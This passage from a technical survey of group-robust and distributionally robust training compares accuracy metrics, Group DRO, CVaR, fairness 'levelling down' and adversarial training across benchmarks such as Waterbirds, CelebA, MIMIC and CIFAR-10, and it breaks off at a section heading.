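The label-noise comparisons above give only worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how much accuracy a method lost elsewhere. Measuring a trade-off takes at least two numbers, and researchers choose from four kinds of accuracy that can differ widely for the same classifier.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Suppose there are G groups that don't overlap. Write a_g for the accuracy on group g, p_g for the group's share of the test data and q_g for its share of the training data. Then

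average accuracy = Σ p_g a_g

adjusted average accuracy = Σ q_g a_g

unbiased accuracy = (1/G) Σ a_g

worst-group accuracy = min over g of a_g

The adjusted version is necessary for Waterbirds because its held-out images have a different mix of groups from its training images. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose between models, half the images of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background. The last column below gives invented accuracies for a classifier that relies partly on the background.

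| Group | Share of training images | Share of validation images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 95% |

This classifier has an average accuracy of 85.1% on the validation mix, an adjusted average of 97.1%, an unbiased accuracy of 82.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

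Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the evaluation data as well as on the classifier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network by ERM to tell dark squares from bright ones. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background indicated the correct label. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same pattern, but 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size.

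The adjusted average does not depend on the mix of groups in the test set. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) uses it for Waterbirds, as Sagawa and colleagues did earlier. But the adjusted average gives waterbirds on land a weight of only 1.2%, so failure on that group barely lowers it.

Unbiased accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, so a gain in one group can hide a loss in another. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, the classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and the opacity of a watermark was a misleading clue. Group DRO raised the mean accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 56.3%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

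Worst-group accuracy would reveal that loss, but it depends on only one group. Seo and Han compared two simple ways to balance the groups in Waterbirds. The first keeps every image and gives those in rare groups more weight. The second discards images until all four groups are as small as the smallest, which removes 95% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was almost equal, at 86.1% with reweighting and 86.5% with discarding, but average accuracy was 95.1% with reweighting and 87.3% with discarding. Ranking the methods by worst-group accuracy alone would put discarding slightly ahead, even though its average accuracy was almost eight points lower.

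Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often small. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men among 19,867 portraits. An accuracy of around 50% on 182 images has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

### Robust coverage

A trained classifier gives one pair of accuracies, but a simple adjustment can often move it to others. Seo and Han multiply each class's score by a constant before picking the highest, and trace a curve by varying the constants. Their robust coverage summarises the whole curve as the area under its Pareto frontier. With s for a choice of constants and D = 1,000, it is

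coverage = (1/D) Σ over d from 0 to D − 1 of max { worst-group accuracy at s, where average accuracy at s ≥ d/D }

Each term is the highest worst-group accuracy among settings whose average accuracy reaches the minimum set for that term. If no setting reaches the minimum, the term is zero.

In the example with two Gaussian classes, moving the cut has the same effect as changing the constants. Coverage is 77.4% whether training left the cut at 1.10 or at 0, because either cut can be moved to the other's position. If the classifier decides a tenth of the cases by coin toss, coverage falls to 70.9%. Coverage therefore falls when a classifier wastes accuracy, but not when it only moves along the frontier.

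Results on CelebA show that a single operating point can be misleading. In Seo and Han's runs, ERM scored 34.5% on the worst group and 95.5% on average, while JTT, which trains a second network on the first one's mistakes, scored 75.1% and 89.8%. But JTT's coverage is 77.3%, against 83.0% for ERM, so ERM's network offers a better range of trade-offs once both can be adjusted. Group DRO does improve on ERM, with a coverage of 87.3%, but the gain is only 4.3 points, compared with 53.9 points in worst-group accuracy before any adjustment.

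The result still depends on the choice of measure. On CelebA, ERM and Group DRO have nearly equal coverage, at 88.1% and 88.3%, when unbiased accuracy replaces worst-group accuracy. Coverage also depends mostly on floors that few users would consider. In the Gaussian example, floors below 84.1% account for 70.8 of the 77.4 points. Someone who will accept only a small loss of average accuracy needs to see the curve itself.

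### The cost on clean benchmarks

Few papers report robust coverage yet, so most evidence consists of single pairs of accuracies. The table below compares ERM with DRO on data without added noise. The 2026 rows come from Jo and colleagues, the 2024 rows from Seo and Han, and the 2021 rows from Zhai and colleagues. In each pair, the ERM figure comes first. The last column gives the loss in average accuracy divided by the gain in worst-group accuracy.

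| Year | Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Waterbirds | Group DRO | 62.6% → 90.6% | 97.3% → 92.7% | 0.16 |
| 2026 | CelebA | Group DRO | 47.7% → 89.3% | 94.9% → 92.6% | 0.06 |
| 2026 | CivilComments | Group DRO | 58.6% → 69.0% | 92.1% → 89.9% | 0.21 |
| 2024 | Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.3% → 88.0% | 97.2% → 95.8% | 0.12 |
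| 2024 | CelebA | Group DRO | 34.5% → 88.4% | 95.5% → 93.2% | 0.04 |
| 2024 | CivilComments | Group DRO | 54.5% → 67.7% | 92.3% → 90.0% | 0.17 |
| 2021 | CelebA | CVaR | 53.9% → 66.4% | 95.0% → 82.8% | 0.97 |
| 2021 | CelebA | χ²-DRO | 53.9% → 67.8% | 95.0% → 83.9% | 0.81 |
| 2021 | CivilComments | CVaR | 64.6% → 63.9% | 92.0% → 89.1% | no gain |
| 2021 | CivilComments | χ²-DRO | 64.6% → 65.6% | 92.0% → 90.1% | 2.1 |

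With known groups, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, and worst-group accuracy rose by at least about five points for each point lost. Without group labels, CVaR on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 12.2. On CivilComments, CVaR and χ²-DRO lowered average accuracy by two to three points, but the changes in worst-group accuracy were smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so the ratio of 2.1 means little.

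A method can have a low ratio and still misclassify many more people. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training portraits, or 85 in every 10,000. If they are the worst group both with and without Group DRO, the 2026 figures imply that it classifies about 35 more of them correctly. Average accuracy falls by 2.3 points, or 230 portraits in 10,000, so Group DRO must misclassify about 265 more portraits of other people. That is seven or eight new mistakes for each one corrected. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the relative harm of the mistakes, as it did for the two Gaussian classes.

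### Why known groups make the exchange cheaper

On CelebA, Group DRO's adversary can put most of the weight on blond men, whom the network misclassifies because it treats a male face as evidence of dark hair. Removing this association improves accuracy across the group and need not change other predictions much.

CVaR gives blond men more weight only if their losses are high. Zhai and colleagues tried several values of α on CelebA and got the best worst-group accuracy with α = 0.1, about twelve times the share of blond men. At that value, the weight goes to the tenth of the training set with the highest losses, which is 16,277 portraits. Even if all 1,387 blond men were among them, they would have only 8.5% of the weight, and the rest would go to portraits that are hard for other reasons.

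Setting α to 0.0085, to match the group's true size, would limit the tail to 1,387 portraits, and mislabelled portraits could take up some of those places. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, which would be some 814 portraits, enough to fill 59% of the tail.

The 2021 figures may overstate how much average accuracy drops without group labels, because the team picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy, regardless of the average. A setting that aimed for a smaller gain might have lost less average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy gained. But the difference between losing two points and losing twelve is large, and a plausible reason for it is that CVaR puts weight on the wrong examples.

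### Why ERM baselines differ

ERM's worst-group accuracy varies more between studies than Group DRO's does. On CelebA, ERM's is 34.5%, 41.1%, 47.7% or 53.9%, depending on the paper, while its average accuracy is between 94.8% and 95.5%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 88.4% in one comparison and 89.3% in the other.

Ordinary training only weakly constrains a network's accuracy on such a small group. If accuracy on blond men changes by 19 points, average accuracy changes by less than 0.2 points. Chance and choices that hardly affect the average can therefore have a large effect on worst-group accuracy. Across Seo and Han's three ERM runs on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

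One of these choices is the architecture. Seo and Han used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, for CelebA and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for Waterbirds. For CivilComments, they used DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, whereas Zhai and colleagues used the full BERT. Another choice is when to stop training. ERM reached 53.9% accuracy on the worst group in the test set when Zhai and colleagues stopped training at its best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and 45.8% when they stopped at its best average accuracy.

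The definition of the groups varies too. Zhai and colleagues replaced the usual four CelebA groups with 16 overlapping ones, combining hair colour with each of eight attributes: male, female, young, old, attractive, not attractive, straight-haired and wavy-haired. They included attractiveness to cover bias among the people who labelled the portraits, and hairstyle because the shape of the hair may mislead a network trained to recognise blond hair. ERM misclassified about 20% of people with straight blond hair, a much higher share than for the other combinations of hair colour and style.

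The 16 groups include the usual four, so a classifier can do no better on the worst of the 16 than on the worst of the four. The finer division therefore cannot explain why this team's ERM baseline is the highest of all. The cause must be the training or the choice of stopping point.

Comparisons are therefore safest within one study. Comparing the 2024 result for Group DRO on Waterbirds with the 2026 baseline would give a gain of 25.4 points, but the gain within the 2024 study was 11.7. The 2026 comparison also mixes sources, because Jo and colleagues took results from the original papers wherever they could. For AFR on Waterbirds, this gives a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%, whereas their own run of the method gave 88.3%. The 2024 rows are better evidence of how much average accuracy is lost, because one team trained both classifiers. The loss on these three datasets is small in both the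 2024 and 2026 rows, but the gain on Waterbirds is less than half as large in the 2024 rows.

### A check with eight examples per group

These benchmarks have far more minority examples than many real projects would. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested correction methods on small, heavily biased datasets, most of them with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation. They first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM, then applied Group DRO to the trained network.

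On two versions of the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.4% and from 40.6% to 43.0%. The smallest group in the test set has 165 images, so these gains amount to two and four more images classified correctly. Group DRO gained over 40 points on the same task in both larger comparisons.

It did much better elsewhere. It raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine tests, all except one version of the task with smiling faces and watermarks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% on one version of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the misleading clue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

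The poor result on hair colour may have occurred because the ERM network already classified every training image correctly, including the minority ones, which left little loss for Group DRO to reweight. But the same was true of the dark and bright squares, where worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 50.3%. Eight images may be enough to learn a simple pattern from but too few to represent people of a given gender and hair colour. Applying Group DRO from the start, as its inventors did, might also have produced larger gains. The results do not contradict the small drop in average accuracy found on the large benchmarks, but they suggest that keeping the drop small depends on having enough minority examples.

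### Choosing a model with and without group labels

For each setting they try, researchers get one classifier after each pass through the training data. Most published results are for whichever of these classifiers has the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. This includes results for methods that need no group labels during training, such as JTT and AFR.

The labelled set has to contain enough images from each minority group. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a classifier that is right on 40% of the group will score 100% about one time in six. Delzer and Bender consider selection unreliable under these conditions. On the watermarked faces, for example, Group DRO reached 4.8% accuracy on the worst group with the true group labels, but 40.8% with labels from an automated tool that had correctly identified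 only a fifth of the images it placed in one minority group. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals, where worse labels give better results, mainly to the tiny validation groups.

Choosing a model without any group labels was an open problem in 2021. Zhai and colleagues trained networks on CelebA and compared several ways of choosing among them. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with α = 0.2 for both forms of DRO.

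| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by highest average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

χ²-DRO beats ERM by almost ten points when group labels are used to choose the checkpoint. Without them, it falls more than 20 points behind, because its accuracy swings so much during training that a poorly chosen checkpoint can be far less accurate. Choosing α also requires group labels. Even when they guide the choice of checkpoint, CVaR does worse than ERM at α = 0.2, though it does better at α = 0.1.

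Without group labels, the obvious ways to choose a classifier fail for different reasons. Choosing the one with the fewest mistakes in its worst fraction of examples amounts to choosing the one with the highest average accuracy, by Hu and colleagues' result on 0–1 loss. CVaR loss avoids this problem, but it is only an upper bound on the worst-group loss. Selecting by CVaR would favor a classifier with a CVaR of 1.8 and a worst-group loss of 1.7 over one with a CVaR of 2.0 and a worst-group loss of 1.5, even though the second does better on the worst group.

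Zhai and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the same theorem. For any selection rule that ignores group labels, the groups can be drawn so that its choice is no better than the classifier with the highest average accuracy. A rule can therefore have a guarantee only if it assumes something about the groups.

A 2026 result on Waterbirds looks more encouraging. Jo and colleagues ran their similarity-based method without group labels, comparing the training images with the whole validation set and choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on it. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. But birds on unusual backgrounds make up half of that validation set, compared with 5% of the training set, so its average accuracy gives these minority groups a large weight. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that this balance probably helped. In CelebA's validation set, blond men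 are only 0.9% of the portraits, so average accuracy there would barely reflect how well a model classifies them.

Another approach replaces group labels with a teacher who can judge individual images. Delzer and Bender tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. The teacher then decides whether the true class has also changed. For example, if a smile classifier changes its answer after an edit that makes a watermark bolder but does not make the face smile, the classifier was relying on the watermark. The method adds such images to the training data with their correct labels and selects the model for which the teacher most often agrees that the class has changed.

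On the two versions of the hair-colour task, this raised worst-group accuracy to 52.1% and 67.9%, well above Group DRO's results, though the added images probably account for much of the gain. On one version of Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, standing in for a human expert, who in practice would have to judge thousands of edited images.

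## When does the worst-off group lose accuracy too?

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA by tens of points, but only after changes to the network's training settings. With ordinary settings, it gained nothing on CelebA. In some other studies, training meant to help the worst-off group, or to make groups equal, left that group worse off than ERM did.

### Memorising the small group

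A modern network has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the unusual ones. Once it does, the training loss is close to zero in every group. The classifier is then nearly optimal for both ERM, which minimizes the average loss, and Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, even if it does badly on new data.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 using Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading clue is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training examples and new ones.

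| Settings | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, new | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
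| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With default settings, both methods classified almost every training example correctly, but on CelebA they did equally badly on new portraits from the worst group. The networks had memorised the rare training portraits without learning a rule that worked for similar people.

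The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training example, either by penalising the squared size of its parameters, here 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual, or by ending training early. Some training errors then become unavoidable, and the weight given to each group determines which groups they fall on. Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM) they fell on the small groups, so regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced it from 60.0% to 21.3%.

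Comparing the two methods at the same regularisation strength therefore exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO. With early stopping, the gap on Waterbirds is 79 points, but the gap between each method's best result in the table is 26 points (60.0% for ERM and 86.0% for Group DRO).

### Why the weights can drop out

A toy version of Waterbirds with ten training images shows how reweighting can have no effect. Each image has a background feature of strength 1, a bird-shape feature of strength 0.3, and a detail of strength 1 that no other image shares. Nine birds are on their usual background and one is not. A linear model starts from zero and trains with squared loss until it fits all ten labels.

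The model ends with a parameter of 0.53 for the background and 0.91 for the shape. The parameter for the unique detail is 0.20 in each ordinary image and 1.25 in the odd one, so the model has fitted the odd image mainly by memorising its detail. A new bird on the wrong background lacks that detail, so its score is 0.3 × 0.91 − 0.53, or about −0.25, and the model misclassifies it.

Giving the odd image nine times the weight changes none of these numbers. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the ten training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters are always such a combination. Only one combination fits all ten labels, so training ends at the same parameters with or without the extra weight, though it takes a different path to them.

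A very strong penalty makes the weights matter again, because it makes the parameters nearly proportional to the weighted sum of the examples. With equal weights, the background parameter is much larger than the shape parameter, and the model still misclassifies the new bird. If the odd image counts as much as the other nine together, the background terms cancel out and the model classifies the bird by its shape.

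In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result for methods that reweight the examples during training, including Group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, every such method reaches the same parameters as ERM, provided that both start from the same point and the training error goes to zero. The error does go to zero if the steps are small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. For fully connected networks, the difference from ERM's predictions vanishes as the layers get wider. A penalty on the parameters can keep these methods from matching ERM only if it is large enough to lower training accuracy significantly.

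The theorem describes what happens after unlimited training, so it doesn't cover a pretrained 50-layer image network that trains for a limited time. That may be why Group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds with default settings. The theory would predict the equal results on CelebA, but the Waterbirds result shows that reweighting can still help when a model fits the training data perfectly. Zhai nevertheless concluded in 2025 that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data shift.

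### Too few examples to measure

Even a network that has not memorised its data can be misled by a small group. If the true error rate is e, the error measured on n fresh examples has a standard error of

√(e(1 − e)/n)

At an error rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured error rate is 5.7 percentage points for a group of 50 and 0.57 points for a group of 5,000. If both groups have that true error rate, the smaller one will look at least five points worse than the larger one in about one sample in five.

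Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favors groups whose measured error is too high by chance. With twenty groups of 50 examples, all with a true error rate of 20%, the highest measured rate averages about 31%. An adversary that relies on these measurements puts its weight on a group that is no worse off than the others. The learner then fits the quirks of those 50 examples, which loses some accuracy on the other groups and does little for new members of the selected group.

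Training examples introduce a further error in the opposite direction. The classifier has already adapted to them, so their loss is too low, particularly in small groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images. For the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. They therefore added a correction that depends on the group's size n_g:

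minimise over θ: max over groups g of { average training loss on g + C/√n_g }

The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the correction was too strong, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. On CelebA, the correction raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1.

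Fixed weights can also give small groups too much weight. In a separate comparison on MultiNLI, the same team sampled all six groups equally often, so each of the 1,521 examples in the smallest group counted about 23 times as much as under ERM. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. The worst-group drop is within the figures' uncertainty, but equal sampling clearly did not help. Group DRO, which adjusts its weights according to each group's loss, reached 77.7% on the worst group.

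### Groups missing from the list

Group DRO can protect only listed groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a result about unlisted groups. They assume that the population divides into at least two non-overlapping groups, each with a positive share, and that each objective has a minimiser among the available models. Their ERM classifier minimises the loss over the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

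Under these conditions, there is at least one group whose omission from the list means that either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO cannot improve on it, or some Group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

Suppose the population has two groups, and only one is listed for Group DRO. If the listed group has a share p of the population and Group DRO lowers its loss by d compared with ERM, the omitted group's loss must rise by at least dp/(1 − p), because ERM already had the lowest possible overall loss. When the listed group makes up 90% of the population, the omitted group's loss rises by at least nine times as much as the listed group's falls. In the example with two Gaussian classes, Group DRO would predict "common" every time if only the common class were listed. The error on that class would fall from 1.8% to zero, but the error on the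 rare class would rise from 53.9% to 100%.

The proof does not show that every omitted group is harmed, or how often harm occurs in practice. An omitted group that resembles a listed one may benefit. But the relevant groups can be hard to list in advance. Gourabathina and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination and prior infection kept changing which groups of patients mattered clinically.

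A listed group can also contain an unlisted subgroup. If most training pictures of waterbirds on land show forests, Group DRO gives little weight to waterbirds on other kinds of land, because it minimises the average loss within the group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) addresses shifts within groups by letting the adversary also alter the network's internal representation of each example, up to a limit set for each group. An earlier version of this approach made the limit proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so smaller groups got more protection. The 2026 method learns the limits from validation data with group labels, which can reveal a neglected subgroup only if the data contain examples of it.

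### Equality by making everyone worse off

Many fairness methods try to close the gap between groups instead of improving the worst-off one. Philosophers and lawyers call it "levelling down" when equality is achieved by making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to choosing the most accurate model that satisfies an equality rule. If the worse-off group is hard to improve, that model is often one that makes more mistakes on the other group.

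In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise 13 facial attributes in CelebA and compared accuracy for men and women, as the dataset labels them. They tested fairness methods including oversampling, penalties on the gap between groups, synthetic images, and training against a second network that predicts gender. Every existing method lowered accuracy on the worse-off group compared with the same network trained without a fairness method. The better-off group lost more, so the gap narrowed and the methods appeared to work.

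Memorisation again explains much of this. If a network fits every training image, its training accuracy is 100% for both groups, so it already satisfies a rule requiring equal training accuracy. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which training accuracy does not measure. Anything that makes the network worse overall can still narrow the gap, and Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods may narrow it this way, by adding noise to the gradients or unsuitable images to the data.

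One common measure of fairness makes this loss of accuracy hard to notice. It is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with an attribute in each group whom the classifier correctly identifies as having it. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero, which counts as perfect fairness.

Zietlow and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation directly. Their method uses an image generator to blend similar faces, and adds the resulting images for whichever group is doing worst on held-out data. In a test with 10,000 training images and 32 attributes, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-off gender and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the more accurate classifier.

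### What a minimax objective leaves undecided

A minimax objective neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down, which means raising the better-off group's error without lowering the worst-off group's. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 20% and 10% on two groups, and another has 20% on both. A rule that requires equal error would select the second classifier. A minimax rule gives both the same score, because the highest error is 20% in each case.

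*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses a definition that shows this weakness. A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model lowers every group's loss at once. The classifier with 20% error on both groups can be weakly Pareto optimal, since the alternative improves only one group. The paper proves that a weakly Pareto optimal model is minimax optimal if it is also fair, meaning that the groups' losses are in fixed proportions. With equal proportions, the proof therefore applies to a classifier that needlessly gives up accuracy on the better-off group.

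Minimax Pareto fairness, the criterion of Martinez and colleagues, breaks the tie by limiting the choice to classifiers on the Pareto frontier and minimizing worst-group risk among them. The classifier with 20% error on both groups is not on the frontier, because the alternative has lower error on one group and no higher error on the other.

Their algorithm stays on the frontier by minimising a weighted sum of the group risks, with every weight above zero. If another classifier were better for one group and no worse for the rest, its weighted sum would be lower, and the algorithm would have chosen it. After each round, the algorithm raises the weights of groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest maximum group risk found so far. The tie can reappear if a better-off group's weight falls to zero, because that group's risk then no longer affects the sum.

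Martinez and colleagues also show that no group does better under an equal-risk classifier than under the minimax Pareto classifier. If every group has the same risk, that risk is also the highest group risk, so it cannot be below the minimax value. The minimax Pareto classifier keeps every group's risk at or below that value. If a law requires equal risk, a developer can start from the minimax Pareto classifier and deliberately worsen the results for the better-off groups.

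In an experiment on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the minimax Pareto classifier had a mean accuracy of 78.3% over eight groups and 72.6% on the worst group. An adjustment meant to equalise accuracy across the groups cut the mean to 72.3%, while the worst group's accuracy stayed about the same, at 72.0%. The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 17.1 to 11.4 points, almost entirely because the better-off groups lost accuracy.

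### Hospital records and chest X-rays

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and five forms of DRO. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The five prediction tasks, which included death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, used patients from three databases of health records. The largest sample had 212,140 patients.

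With few exceptions, no method did better than ERM for any group. Some exceptions were in calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes). For instance, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and DRO improved it slightly for patients aged 75 to 90.

When patients were grouped by age, DRO predicted death less well than ERM, especially for younger patients. Younger patients' predicted risks were less accurate, and the model was also worse at ranking patients by risk, as measured by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

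The difference in death rates may explain this. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.7% of those aged 18 to 29, and cross-entropy loss tends to be higher where the outcome is less predictable. An adversary that compares raw losses will therefore give the most weight to the oldest group, even if that group's loss cannot fall much further.

One form of DRO compared the groups by AUC instead, and it harmed the younger groups most. Sampling error may be the reason. The youngest group had 24,638 patients but only about 170 deaths, too few to estimate AUC precisely. ERM's AUC for that group was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

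Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine methods on two large collections of X-rays in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). They chose the settings with the best worst-group AUC on validation data, which should have favoured methods designed for the worst group. The results they report in full are for a classifier that identifies X-rays with no sign of disease. In those results, no method significantly beat ERM with balanced groups on any measure. Group DRO brought no significant gain, and JTT was worse and less well calibrated.

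They then examined three methods that penalise differences in error rates, gradually increasing the penalty from zero. The gaps eventually closed, but the AUC fell for all groups and calibration became much worse. No penalty setting improved the classifier for any group, because any gain in detecting one kind of case came with a loss in detecting the other.

Poor labels may explain part of the original gap. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that an automatic system had labelled as showing no disease, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group on which the classifiers also did worst. Neither reweighting nor an equality rule can correct wrong labels. If the test labels are wrong too, the measured accuracy is unreliable.

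In a 2026 comparison, Gourabathina and colleagues found similar failures without group labels. On records of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM classified 93.3% of the worst group correctly, while JTT and AFR scored well below that. Their own method keeps the ERM network and adds a small correction in the directions where its errors are concentrated. It raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on those records and by 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of intensive-care records.

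### Where worst-case training did help

The medical failures seem to conflict with the large gains from Group DRO on image and text benchmarks, and with another result from Martinez and colleagues on MIMIC-III. Their classifier predicted death from clinical notes and raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. But Pfohl and colleagues also predicted death from MIMIC-III and found that ERM was best for every group.

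Much of the difference probably comes from how the groups were defined. Martinez and colleagues grouped patients by age, ethnicity and whether they died. An ordinary classifier rarely predicts death, so it does badly on patients who die, and predicting death more often corrects many of those errors. Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients only by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, so each group contains both patients who died and patients who survived. Much of their evidence also concerns the AUC, which does not change when a classifier merely predicts death more often.

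Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI also use the label to define the groups, and each has a misleading clue that the network can learn to ignore. When Martinez and colleagues predicted income from census data with only men and women as groups, their method raised a linear model's accuracy for men, the worse-off group, only from 80.5% to 81.0%. Zietlow and colleagues saw the same contrast when they added synthetic images for the worst group. The images made almost no difference when the groups were men and women. When each gender was also split by whether the person had the attribute, with 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

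Even when the minimax method improves worst-group accuracy, simpler methods may provide most of the gain. On MIMIC-III, sampling the eight groups equally achieved 89% of the minimax method's improvement, raising worst-group accuracy to 66.8% and leaving average accuracy at 79.4%. The minimax method raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.8 points but lowered average accuracy by another 3.2 points.

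## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training alters the inputs and leaves their weights equal, so with n training examples the learner solves

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, from 3.5% to 45.8%.

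If mistakes on altered and unaltered images do equal harm, then by these figures adversarial training is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 16% of inputs, a rate that few systems face.

### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary solves a separate problem for each input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way to approximate the solution, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back inside the permitted set if it has left, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

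A linear classifier shows the difference from reweighting. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), where the label y is +1 or −1, and a negative margin means a mistake. If the adversary may change each feature by up to ε, the worst change lowers the margin by

ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

which is the same for every example. Take three examples with margins of 3, 0.5 and −4, the last of them mislabelled, and suppose the attack costs one unit of margin. The margins become 2, −0.5 and −5, and each example still has a third of the weight. CVaR with α = 1/3 would leave the inputs alone and put all the weight on the mislabelled example.

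Adversarial training is still a form of DRO, with a different uncertainty set. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić et al., 2024) cites several proofs that it equals DRO over a type-∞ Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions the adversary can reach by moving each data point at most a fixed distance. This adversary cannot put extra weight on outliers, so the weighting problem that harms CVaR does not explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

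### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

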